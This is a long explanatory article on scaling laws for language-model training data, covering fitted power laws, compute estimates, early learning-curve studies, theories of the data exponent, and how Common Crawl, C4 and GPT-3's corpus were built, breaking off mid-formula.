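# Scaling laws for training data and why AI developers draw on the same web text

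## What it means for a model to improve with more data

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict how far a language model's error falls as its developer adds parameters, training text and computing power. To obtain one, researchers train many small models, measure the error of each, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to predict the error of a much larger model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, and that developers and investors base major spending decisions on it. It adds that the pattern describes past results and may fail at scales nobody has tried.

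Training text is harder to increase than parameters or computing power. A developer can add parameters by changing a few settings and can buy more computing power, but text has to exist already, or someone has to produce it.

### Predicting the next token

Scaling laws mostly concern pretraining, the first and most computationally demanding stage of building a large language model. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole training set. Ordinary web pages can serve as training material because the text already contains the correct continuation, so nobody has to label it.

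A model predicts tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before training starts. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that one token is around 0.8 of an English word, or about four bytes of plain text. A 100,000-word novel is therefore about 125,000 tokens, and a trillion tokens is about eight million such novels.

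Researchers measure a model's error by its loss, which is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token scores 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 1/2, and 4.6 if it was 1/100, so a lower loss is better. Researchers compute the loss on text kept out of training, since a model could do well on its training text by memorizing it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set aside 660 million of its 22.9 billion tokens for this purpose. Its tokenizer had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that had learned nothing and gave them all equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among about 20 tokens.

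### The cost of training

Training compute is the number of elementary arithmetic operations that a training run takes. A simple rule gives it to a good approximation. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a model with N parameters needs 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, 4N. That makes 6N operations per token, and for D training tokens:

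C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate, and it has proved a good approximation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The estimate was 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed count was 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. The estimate mainly omits the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those N should include only the active ones.

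Regulators use the same arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models fall under the EU's AI Act. In an example in the annex, the Commission calculates that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

This rule multiplies the number of parameters, N, by the number of tokens, D, so a developer on a fixed budget who doubles the tokens must halve the parameters. The compute-optimal split between the two gives the lowest loss for that budget. In 2022, researchers revised their estimate of this split sharply towards more text.

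### Power laws

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For training data, the usual form is:

L(D) = E + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens and B is a positive constant. The data exponent, β, determines how quickly more text reduces the loss. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of data can remove because language is only partly predictable. Many words could follow "she opened the", for example, and the best any model can do is give each one the right probability. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) identifies E with the entropy of the text, the standard measure of its unpredictability. The rest of the loss, B / D^β, is the reducible loss.

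Subtract E from both sides and take logarithms, and the formula becomes:

log(L − E) = log B − β log D

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −β. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, where each step along an axis multiplies by ten, the reducible loss therefore falls in a straight line that a researcher can extend. Researchers can't observe E directly, so they estimate it together with B and β, and a wrong value of E bends the line. Slopes also differ from one experimental setting to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, recommends reading the law as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem.

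Suppose that the exponent β is 0.3, the floor is 2.00, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens has a loss of 2.80, of which 0.80 is reducible. Doubling the data multiplies the reducible part by 2^−0.3, or about 0.81, removing about 19% of it. Using ten times the data multiplies it by 10^−0.3, or almost exactly one half.

| Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.80 | 2.80 |
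| 20 billion | 0.65 | 2.65 |
| 100 billion | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| 1 trillion | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 10 trillion | 0.10 | 2.10 |

Multiplying D by any factor k multiplies the reducible loss by k^−β, whether D starts at a million or a trillion. Each halving therefore requires the same multiple of data, which is ten in this example. The amount of text added still grows, from 90 billion tokens for the first halving in the table to 9 trillion for the third. For equal absolute reductions in loss, even the multiple grows. Reducing the loss by 0.10 takes about 1.6 times the data when it starts at 0.80, but ten times the data when it starts at 0.20.

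An exponent of 0.3 is favorable to the developer. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.095 for data, using a formula with no floor on the loss. At that rate, doubling the data reduces the loss by about 6%, and halving the loss would require roughly 1,500 times as much text.

All this holds only while data is the bottleneck. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, set out the fuller version now in common use:

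L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The middle term is the error that comes from a model too small to represent all the patterns in the language, and the last is the error that comes from too little text. More data shrinks only the last term. Adding text to a small model eventually brings little improvement because the middle term remains, and the last term similarly limits a developer who enlarges the model without finding more text, so ambitious developers increase both model size and the amount of text.

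The smooth curve is also an average over many predictions, which may not improve smoothly individually. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) breaks the loss down by individual token in context to find out where the power law comes from. One possible explanation is that a model learns to predict different tokens at different points as it scales, each in something like a step, and that these steps add up to a smooth curve. If so, a scaling law can predict the average well without predicting when a model will acquire a particular piece of knowledge.

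### Training tokens and unique tokens

D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats. The number of unique tokens is the size of the training set. An epoch is one full pass over that set, so training for four epochs on 100 billion unique tokens gives a D of 400 billion.

The two figures can differ greatly. One model in the European Commission's annex made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens of text, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. The 6ND compute rule gives the same result for these repeated tokens as for 10 trillion different ones.

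Lovelace and colleagues point out that the standard law treats every token as new. In practice, each further pass over the same text lowers the loss less than the one before. Repetition can eventually raise the loss on other text, because the model fits its training documents too closely. The predicted halving of the reducible loss for ten times the data therefore requires ten times as much different text. A developer who has run out of different text can still increase D by repeating text, but the original prediction no longer applies.

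### Lower loss and better performance

People want a model to answer questions or write working code, not just to have a low loss. Researchers disagree about how closely pretraining loss tracks such abilities.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a very close link between task results and loss on held-out text. Across several model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited dataset, the task results all fell on a single curve when plotted against that loss. Part of this agreement is less impressive than it looks, because on hard benchmarks, where small models score close to chance, the study replaced accuracy with a measure of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, which is itself a kind of loss. But the tasks scored by accuracy also followed a single curve.

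Other results are messier. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely alter the trend. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better results on later tasks, but in three of the five groups of models, a model with lower loss sometimes did worse. *Nexus* (2026) describes a change to the training method that improved task performance while leaving pretraining loss almost unchanged.

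Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data are held fixed. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) similarly finds that the choice of data determines how a model's loss on its training distribution translates into its loss on other text. Two models with equal training losses on different corpora may therefore differ in what they can do. Among models trained on the same corpus, loss is a decent measure of capability, though the weight-decay results suggest that this is a strong tendency rather than a rule.

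Losses per token are also not comparable between models that use different tokenizers, because a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this does not fully solve the problem. Even among untrained models, loss per byte varies with vocabulary size, and on English web text it is lowest near 24,000 tokens. They also examined 85 versions of one network, each trained on the same documents with a different tokenizer. Loss per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores on a set of mathematics problems, the benchmark with the strongest correlation.

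That is hard to reconcile with *Small-Scale Experiments*, which claims that loss tracks capability even when the tokenizer changes. The two may be compatible. The 85 versions were close in size and trained on the same text, so their scores differed by little more than the noise between runs. A relationship that is clear across a thousandfold range of compute can disappear among models this similar.

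Technical improvement does not guarantee commercial value. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although its technical improvement was consistent with the scaling laws.

### Two senses of pooling

"Pooling" can refer to two practices. In the first, a single developer combines many sources, such as web pages, books and computer code, into one training corpus, which adds variity to that model's training data. In the second, many developers draw on the same source, which makes their models' training data more alike. Villalobos and colleagues note that most open web datasets, including C4, RefinedWeb and RedPajama, start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. Developers who train on these datasets are pooling in the second sense, even if they have never been in contact. The two practices often occur together. For example, a developer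 might combine ten sources, eight of which a competitor also uses.

None of the formulas above has a term for where the text comes from. D measures only how much there is, and that amount has grown enormously. Kaplan and colleagues took their 22.9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users. The European Commission's annex includes a model with just 600 million parameters that was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than 1,500 times as many. A developer could get the smaller amount from one website's outgoing links, but would have to look much further for the larger one. The question is whether the demand for more tokens leads developers to combine sources and converge on the same ones, or whether cost, convenience and legal access would have brought them there anyway.

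## The first measured laws (2001 to 2020)

In 2001 the web held hundreds of billions of words, but most researchers in language processing still trained their programs on a million words or fewer. They competed by refining algorithms on the same small datasets. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) tested how well existing algorithms performed when trained on far more text. The two Microsoft researchers wanted a better grammar checker, and they tried this before designing new algorithms.

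Banko and Brill trained programs to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". The program receives a sentence with the word removed and picks one of the candidates. As with next-token prediction, any well-edited text already contains the right answer, so no one has to label examples by hand. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They trained four simple algorithms on increasingly large portions of it and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training text.

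Accuracy was still rising at a billion words. The curves looked "log-linear", meaning each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. The thousandfold increase in text thus removed about two thirds of the mistakes for the first pair and slightly under half for the second.

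More text also improved results more than a better algorithm did. In *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper, Banko and Brill found that the worst of five algorithms, trained on about 20 million words, beat the best one trained on a million. The ranking changed as the training text grew, and a very simple algorithm went from among the best at a million words to the worst at a billion. They also sorted the mistakes that one algorithm still made after a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that had never appeared in the training text, so more text might have helped. In 42%, the nearby words were not enough to determine the answer, so more text would not have helped an algorithm that looked only at those words.

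Banko and Brill also compared pairs of algorithms trained on the same text and counted how often one was right when the other was wrong. The rate fell from 26% after a million words of training to 16% after a billion. Letting three algorithms vote improved accuracy on small corpora but reduced it on the largest ones. Because the algorithms always shared their training text, the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing text from the effect of having more of it. Still, it is an early case of different systems' mistakes overlapping more as their common training set grew.

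### Learning curves in four domains

Banko and Brill plotted curves but fitted no formula to them. Theorists had long derived power laws for how error should fall with the number of examples, usually with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the error. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tested these predictions on machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of processor time.

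For each task they shuffled the training set and cut it into portions, each about twice the size of the last, over a range of two to three orders of magnitude. At each size they searched for the model that did best on held-out data. This kept the size of the model from distorting the effect of the data. Error followed a power law in every domain, but the exponents were much smaller than the theorists' values:

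| Task | Measure of error | Data exponent | Error removed by doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modeling, by word | Loss | 0.066 to 0.070 | 4 to 5% |
| Language modeling, by character | Loss | 0.094 | 6% |
| Translation, German to English | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 8% |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.30 | 19% |
| Image classification | Loss | 0.35 | 22% |

Language modeling gained least from extra data. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data for images, where the exponent is 0.35, and roughly 36,000 times as much for text, where it is 0.066.

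Better model designs did not change this. Hestness and colleagues compared two quite different kinds of network on the word-level task and got nearly the same slope from both, so one design could start from a lower error, but both improved at about the same rate as the data grew. Researchers who wanted steady progress therefore had a strong reason to collect more data. But the exponent does depend on how error is measured. The same image classifiers had an exponent of 0.31 when the researchers counted wrong first guesses, and 0.49 when they counted only images whose correct label was missing from the top five guesses.

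Hestness and colleagues divided a learning curve into three regions. In the small-data region, the model does no better than guessing. Their image classifiers stayed there until they were trained on about 25 pictures of each kind of object. Next comes the power-law region, followed by the irreducible-error region, where the curve flattens at an error floor. Faults in the data, such as wrong labels, can raise this floor above the level set by the task's real unpredictability. Hestness and colleagues saw the irreducible-error region only in toy problems.

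A curve can also flatten because the model is too small. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million parameters at around 860 hours. In language modeling, the size of the best word-level model grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the amount of text, so text had to grow faster than parameters. Three years later, OpenAI's researchers concluded that parameters should grow faster than text.

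The remaining step was to put model size and data size into one formula, which *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) did for both text and images. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), which continues that work, describes OpenAI's 2020 findings as very similar results for language, confirmed at a much larger scale.

### OpenAI's laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues used WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million documents linked from Reddit, totaling 96 gigabytes of text. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Nearly all the models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models since. They left the table that turns tokens into numbers out of their parameter counts because the trends were cleaner without it.

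To isolate the effect of data, they took one model of about 700 million parameters, trained it on portions of WebText2, and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text no longer fell. The results fitted this law:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

D counts each token in the dataset once, even though the model could read its portion several times before the run stopped. The constant 5.4 × 10^13 is the number of tokens at which the formula gives a loss of 1. It depends on the tokenizer and has no deeper meaning. Each doubling of the data cuts the loss by about 6%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 20% (10^−0.095 ≈ 0.80). Over the full range of the experiment, from 22 million tokens to 22 billion, the predicted loss falls from about 4.0 to about 2.1.

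Kaplan and colleagues then varied model size and data together and fitted a joint law:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

The fitted values were α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. With unlimited text the D term vanishes, and the loss is a power law in parameters with exponent 0.076. With unlimited parameters the N term vanishes, leaving a data law like the one above. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.32 with unlimited text, 2.37 with the 22 billion tokens of WebText2, and 2.62 with 2.2 billion tokens. WebText2 was therefore nearly as good as unlimited text for a model of that size.

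The penalty for too little text depended on the ratio of N^0.74 to D, so a model eight times larger needed only about five times as much text to keep the penalty the same. Neither formula includes an irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew the loss had to level off eventually, but they saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

Several checks suggested that the laws held beyond one setup. Changing the network's shape, for example by making it deeper and narrower, altered the loss by only a few percent when the number of parameters stayed the same. The researchers also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl pages. Loss on these texts was higher than loss on WebText2, but the gap stayed nearly constant as both fell.

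The data law had the least evidence behind it, though. It held over a little more than two orders of magnitude in dataset size, compared with six in model size, and the joint fit was poor for the smallest datasets. The two estimates of the data exponent, 0.095 and 0.103, also differ enough to matter in a long extrapolation. Halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much text at the lower value and about 840 times as much at the higher one.

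### Large models on few tokens

The finding with the greatest practical effect concerned the best use of a fixed computing budget. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a further law with one term for model size and another for the number of training steps, S, each of which adjusts the parameters once:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

The exponent for training steps is about ten times the exponent for parameters. Doubling the steps removes about 41% of the loss that comes from short training, while doubling the parameters removes only 5% of the loss that comes from a small model. The loss from short training therefore soon becomes small, and the remaining compute is better used on a larger model. By this calculation, a developer should stop training when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues took 2% as typical in practice. Compared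 with training to that point, their recipe used 2.7 times as many parameters and 7.7 times fewer steps, and reached the same loss with 65% less compute.

From these fits they worked out how model size and data should grow with the compute budget, C:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

According to "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on about 1.9 times as many tokens. With a thousand times the compute, the model should be about 155 times larger and the text only 6.5 times longer. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data". On this view, text was unlikely to run short because the need for it grew so slowly.

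GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, followed this reasoning. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Most of the tokens came from Common Crawl. GPT-3's developers, including several of the researchers behind the scaling laws, said they had relied on those laws in training much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual. By the rule from the first section, the training run took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. For the same number of operations, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives an even larger model, with more than 300 billion parameters, trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens.

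In 2022 researchers at DeepMind overturned the allocation result, finding that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. They attributed part of the difference to Kaplan and colleagues' learning-rate schedule, which was not matched to the length of each run. The more general finding, that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale, still held.

The 2020 paper also identified a point where its scaling laws would contradict each other. If developers increased data as slowly as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, the law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They put this point at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, though these figures could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction. (A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations.) They concluded that their laws had to fail at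 or before this point, and conjectured that it might mark where a model had extracted all the reliable information in text. They thought it was many orders of magnitude away. Within months, training GPT-3 took more than a third of that compute, and developers have since trained models on tens of trillions of tokens.

### Explanations based on the dimension of the data

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for any of their laws, and called the effect of data on very large models "mysterious". A theory would have practical value because a fitted curve doesn't show where it will stop holding. It might also identify the property of text that sets the exponent.

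One family of explanations treats learning as filling in a map. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, started from a simple case in which a model has to learn a smooth function of d independent quantities. Suppose it cuts the space of possible inputs into N small cells and draws a straight-line approximation in each. The width of a cell, s, then shrinks as N^(−1/d). The approximation is wrong by an amount proportional to s², and the loss grows with the square of that error, so it is proportional to s⁴. This gives:

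L ∝ N^(−4/d)

The exponent shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, because each added cell refines a smaller share of the space. For a real network, d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent directions in which the network's internal representation of its inputs varies. This is far smaller than the number of raw inputs.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on small "student" networks trained to imitate random "teacher" networks. They varied the teacher's number of inputs from 2 to 19 and separately measured the intrinsic dimension, d, from the distances between neighboring points in the student's activations. The students' exponents closely matched 4/d, and the exponent for a small image classifier also matched.

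The theory fit language less well. An exponent of 0.076 corresponds to about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured 90 or more in a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier language model. This does not contradict the theory, which predicts only that the exponent should be at least 4/d, but a lower bound that far below the observed value is of little use for prediction. Their method of measuring dimension also becomes unreliable above about 20.

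*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended this argument from parameters to data. If D training examples are scattered over a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new example to its nearest neighbor shrinks as D^(−1/d), and similar reasoning gives a data exponent of about 4/d. Kaplan and colleagues' value of 0.095 would then correspond to about 42 dimensions. Halving the distance between neighbors in 42 dimensions takes 2^42, or about four trillion, times as many examples, which suggests why adding text improves models so slowly.

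Bahri and colleagues also derived how the loss falls when the model size stays fixed and the data grow without limit. The loss approaches its final value with an exponent of 1, whatever the data, and their experiments confirmed this. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 review, points out that this case has little relevance to large language models because developers keep increasing both model size and data. It also describes the causes of scaling laws as poorly understood.

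In teacher-and-student tests the data exponent again followed 4/d, but on standard image datasets the relation was less clear. The exponent changed markedly when Bahri and colleagues added random noise to the images, but not when they merged the labels into broader categories, so it seemed to depend more on the inputs than on the task. If text behaves the same way, the choice of corpus could affect how fast a model improves with more data as well as how good it is at a given size.

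### Explanations based on how often skills are useful

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different mechanism. It assumes that predicting text draws on many separate skills and facts, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Some, such as closing an open bracket, help all the time, while others help very rarely. It also assumes that the k-th most useful quantum is used with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), and that models learn the most frequently used ones first. After a model has learned n quanta, the remaining loss comes from all the rarer ones, which add up to an amount proportional to n^−α.

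The scaling laws then follow from what limits n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so the parameter exponent is α. If learning each skill requires a minimum number of examples in the training text, n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), so the data exponent is α/(1+α).

On this account, a small improvement in loss can come with a large gain in what a model can do. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for parameters in Pythia, a family of openly available models. With that exponent, doubling the data lowers the reducible loss by only about 5% but lets the model learn about 1.9 times as many skills, nearly all of them rare. A developer who wants those skills needs a corpus broad enough to contain several examples of each.

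The mechanism works in an artificial setting, where Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, starting with the common ones, and the average loss fell smoothly. Evidence from real language models is weaker. The loss on most individual tokens improved gradually at several model sizes, which fits the theory only if most predictions draw on many skills at once. The researchers also grouped 10,000 tokens according to which parameters the smallest Pythia model used to predict them, and treated each group as a skill. Under the theory, group sizes should fall with a slope of −1.08, and they measured −1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two slopes agree within that uncertainty, but the measured one implies an α of 0.24, about three times the observed exponent, so the test was very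 unlikely to fail even if the theory were wrong.

The data exponent is a harder problem for this theory, which predicts that it will be α/(1+α), always smaller than the parameter exponent α. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, but the theory predicts 0.071 for data from their parameter exponent. Sharma and Kaplan noted that data exponents were slightly larger than parameter exponents in almost all published results. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with training time, for which the quantization model usually predicts too small an exponent. It proposes a "domino" model, in which skills are learned in sequence and some begin to improve only when others are complete. This makes the exponents for parameters and training time equal, which is closer to published results. But both models predict no power-law gain from parameters when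 the frequency of skills falls exactly as 1/k, and the paper acknowledges that this disagrees with observation.

### Deriving the exponent from text

The frequency 1/k matters in this debate because of Zipf's law, the observation that the k-th most common word in a text appears about 1/k as often as the most common one. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that the frequencies of positions in the board games Connect Four and Pentago also follow a power law, and used the quantization model to connect this to scaling in programs that play them. Much recent theory assumes that power laws in the loss come from power laws already in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that researchers have shown this mathematically for simple linear models and closely related ones, but that it is unclear how well those models represent language.

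*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects the statistics of text to neural scaling in steps, each of which depends on certain assumptions. Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law, by which the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. Heaps' law leads to Hilberg's hypothesis, by which the total unpredictability of a passage contains a part that also grows as a power of its length. A scaling law for neural networks follows from that hypothesis. The paper does not explain why Hilberg's hypothesis should be true of language or what determines the values of the exponents.

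*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent using a formula with no adjustable constants. The formula relies on two measured properties of a text collection: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more preceding text. The intuition is that weak correlations between distant tokens show up only in large samples, so more training text lets a model use a longer stretch of context. The second measurement shows how much that extra context improves prediction.

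Cagnetta and colleagues trained models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written children's stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The results closely matched the theory's predictions on both. This is a stricter test than earlier theories passed for language, because the prediction is derived from the text alone, without another fitted exponent. Both collections are much smaller and more uniform than the web corpora used to train today's large models. Developers of those models still have to measure the exponent by experiment.

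## Common Crawl becomes a common source (2019 to 2021)

Kaplan and colleagues derived their scaling laws from web pages linked on Reddit, but those pages held far too little text to train GPT-3 without heavy repetition. OpenAI took most of the additional text from Common Crawl, which had been archiving web pages since 2008, mainly for academic researchers. Google had already made a training corpus from one month of the archive in 2019, and the practice became common after GPT-3. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for Mozilla, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 were trained on a filtered version of the archive, and the developers of several others had disclosed too little to tell.

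### How the crawler chooses pages

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, the year he left Google. He thought Google's store of web data gave it an advantage newcomers could not match, and he wanted researchers and small companies to have similar data for free. He financed the non-profit himself for most of its existence. It had three employees when Baack studied it in 2023. The archive now holds over 300 billion pages, according to Common Crawl.

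Common Crawl's staff remove very little. They leave it to users to filter out material such as hate speech, because a researcher who wants to measure hate speech needs it left in. Spam is the exception, partly because networks of linked junk pages can trap the crawler.

Each crawl starts from a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion of them in August 2023. The crawler can fetch only a fraction of these in a month, so it needs a way to rank them. Until 2016 it relied mostly on lists of addresses donated by other organizations, such as the search engine blekko. When the donations dwindled, the staff turned to a measure called harmonic centrality, which they calculate from the links between sites:

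H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from site y to site x, and the sum runs over all other sites. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to x's score, and a site two links away adds 1/2. If 100 sites link to x and another 1,000 are two links away, together they add 600. Unlike Google's PageRank, harmonic centrality doesn't give more weight to links from important sites. Common Crawl's staff chose harmonic centrality because they think it is better at avoiding spam.

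The score determines whether a site gets into a crawl and how many of its pages the crawler fetches. Pages that the crawler has never fetched, or not for some time, get extra points. Even so, Baack reports that about half the addresses in each crawl have appeared in earlier ones. The crawler never copies a whole site, so the archive does not contain all of Wikipedia. It also obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages they may visit.

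Common Crawl publishes each crawl as a separate snapshot, about once a month. Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes one with 2.16 billion pages from 34.3 million registered domains, collected over two weeks. About 830 million of the page addresses were new to the archive. Earlier snapshots were larger. Baack gives three to five billion addresses for those published from 2017 to 2023. Common Crawl still advertises three to five billion new pages a month on its home page, but it lists 2.61 billion pages for October 2025 and no more than 2.3 billion for any month of 2026 up to August.

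A single snapshot also contains only some of the pages the archive holds from a site, because the crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). Developers therefore usually combine many snapshots, which gives them more pages but also many copies of the same page.

### From a snapshot to training text

Most of a Common Crawl snapshot is markup, the code that tells a browser how to display a page. The October 2026 snapshot takes up 371 tebibytes uncompressed, or nearly 190 kilobytes per page. In compressed form, the page files take up 86 tebibytes and the text that Common Crawl extracts from them takes up 5.85 tebibytes.

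The first step in making a corpus is extracting text from web pages. Common Crawl's text files include navigation menus and other clutter, so some developers start from the page files instead and run a program that looks for the main body of each page. Many pages have little text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that 58% of captures, or 112.7 billion out of 194.9 billion, yield at least 500 characters of clean text.

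Next, a small classifier estimates the language of each page, and the developer keeps pages whose probability score passes a chosen threshold. For most of the popular corpora, developers kept only English pages.

Developers differ most in how they filter for quality. Some write rules, for example that a line must end in a punctuation mark. Others train a classifier to recognize pages similar to a reference collection they consider good, such as Wikipedia.

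Deduplication is simple for exact copies. A program reduces each document to a short code, called a hash, and deletes documents whose code it has already seen. Near copies, such as the same press release on two news sites, need a measure of similarity. The usual method cuts documents A and B into short overlapping runs of words and calculates the share of runs that they have in common:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

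Comparing every pair of documents this way would take far too long. MinHash instead hashes every run in a document and keeps only the lowest value. The probability that two documents have the same lowest value equals J, so repeating this with several hash functions gives an estimate of J from a few numbers per document.

### C4, one month of the web in English

Google researchers made the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, to train a model called T5. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) describe both in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They took the extracted text of a single Common Crawl snapshot, from April 2019, and kept pages that a language detector judged to be English with at least 99% probability. Within those pages, they kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. They removed very short pages and any page containing a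 curly bracket, which is common in computer code and rare in prose. Where a passage of three sentences occurred more than once, they kept one copy. They also removed every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms.

Google published the recipe but not the resulting text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt it for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and counted what was left at several stages:

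| Stage | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 snapshot | about 2.5 billion | not counted |
| English pages | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After the rules and deduplication | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the obscene-word list | 365 million | 156 billion |

The rules and deduplication together removed about 64% of the English pages but 86% of the tokens, because they also cut lines out of the pages they kept. The word list removed only 8% of the remaining pages, but these held 21% of the remaining tokens, because one listed word was enough to delete a page and long pages are more likely to contain one. C4 ended up with about a ninth of the English text in the snapshot.

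The cleaning helped. When Raffel and colleagues trained the same model on English text without the rules, it did worse on every group of tasks they tested. Both runs used the same number of training tokens, so the difference came from the kind of text, which the scaling formulas leave out. But the rules were crude, and they removed some good text and kept some bad. Baack notes that word lists like C4's also remove harmless pages from LGBTQ communities, while thousands of machine-translated Japanese patents got through the filter.

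### GPT-3 and the meaning of 60%

OpenAI started from 41 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, covering 2016 to 2019. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the compressed text came to 45 terabytes before filtering and 570 gigabytes after.

Where C4 used rules, OpenAI used a classifier. It trained the classifier to tell a reference collection, which included Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books, from unfiltered Common Crawl text. Each page then received a score, s, between 0 and 1, and a partly random rule decided whether to keep it. The probability of keeping a page works out as:

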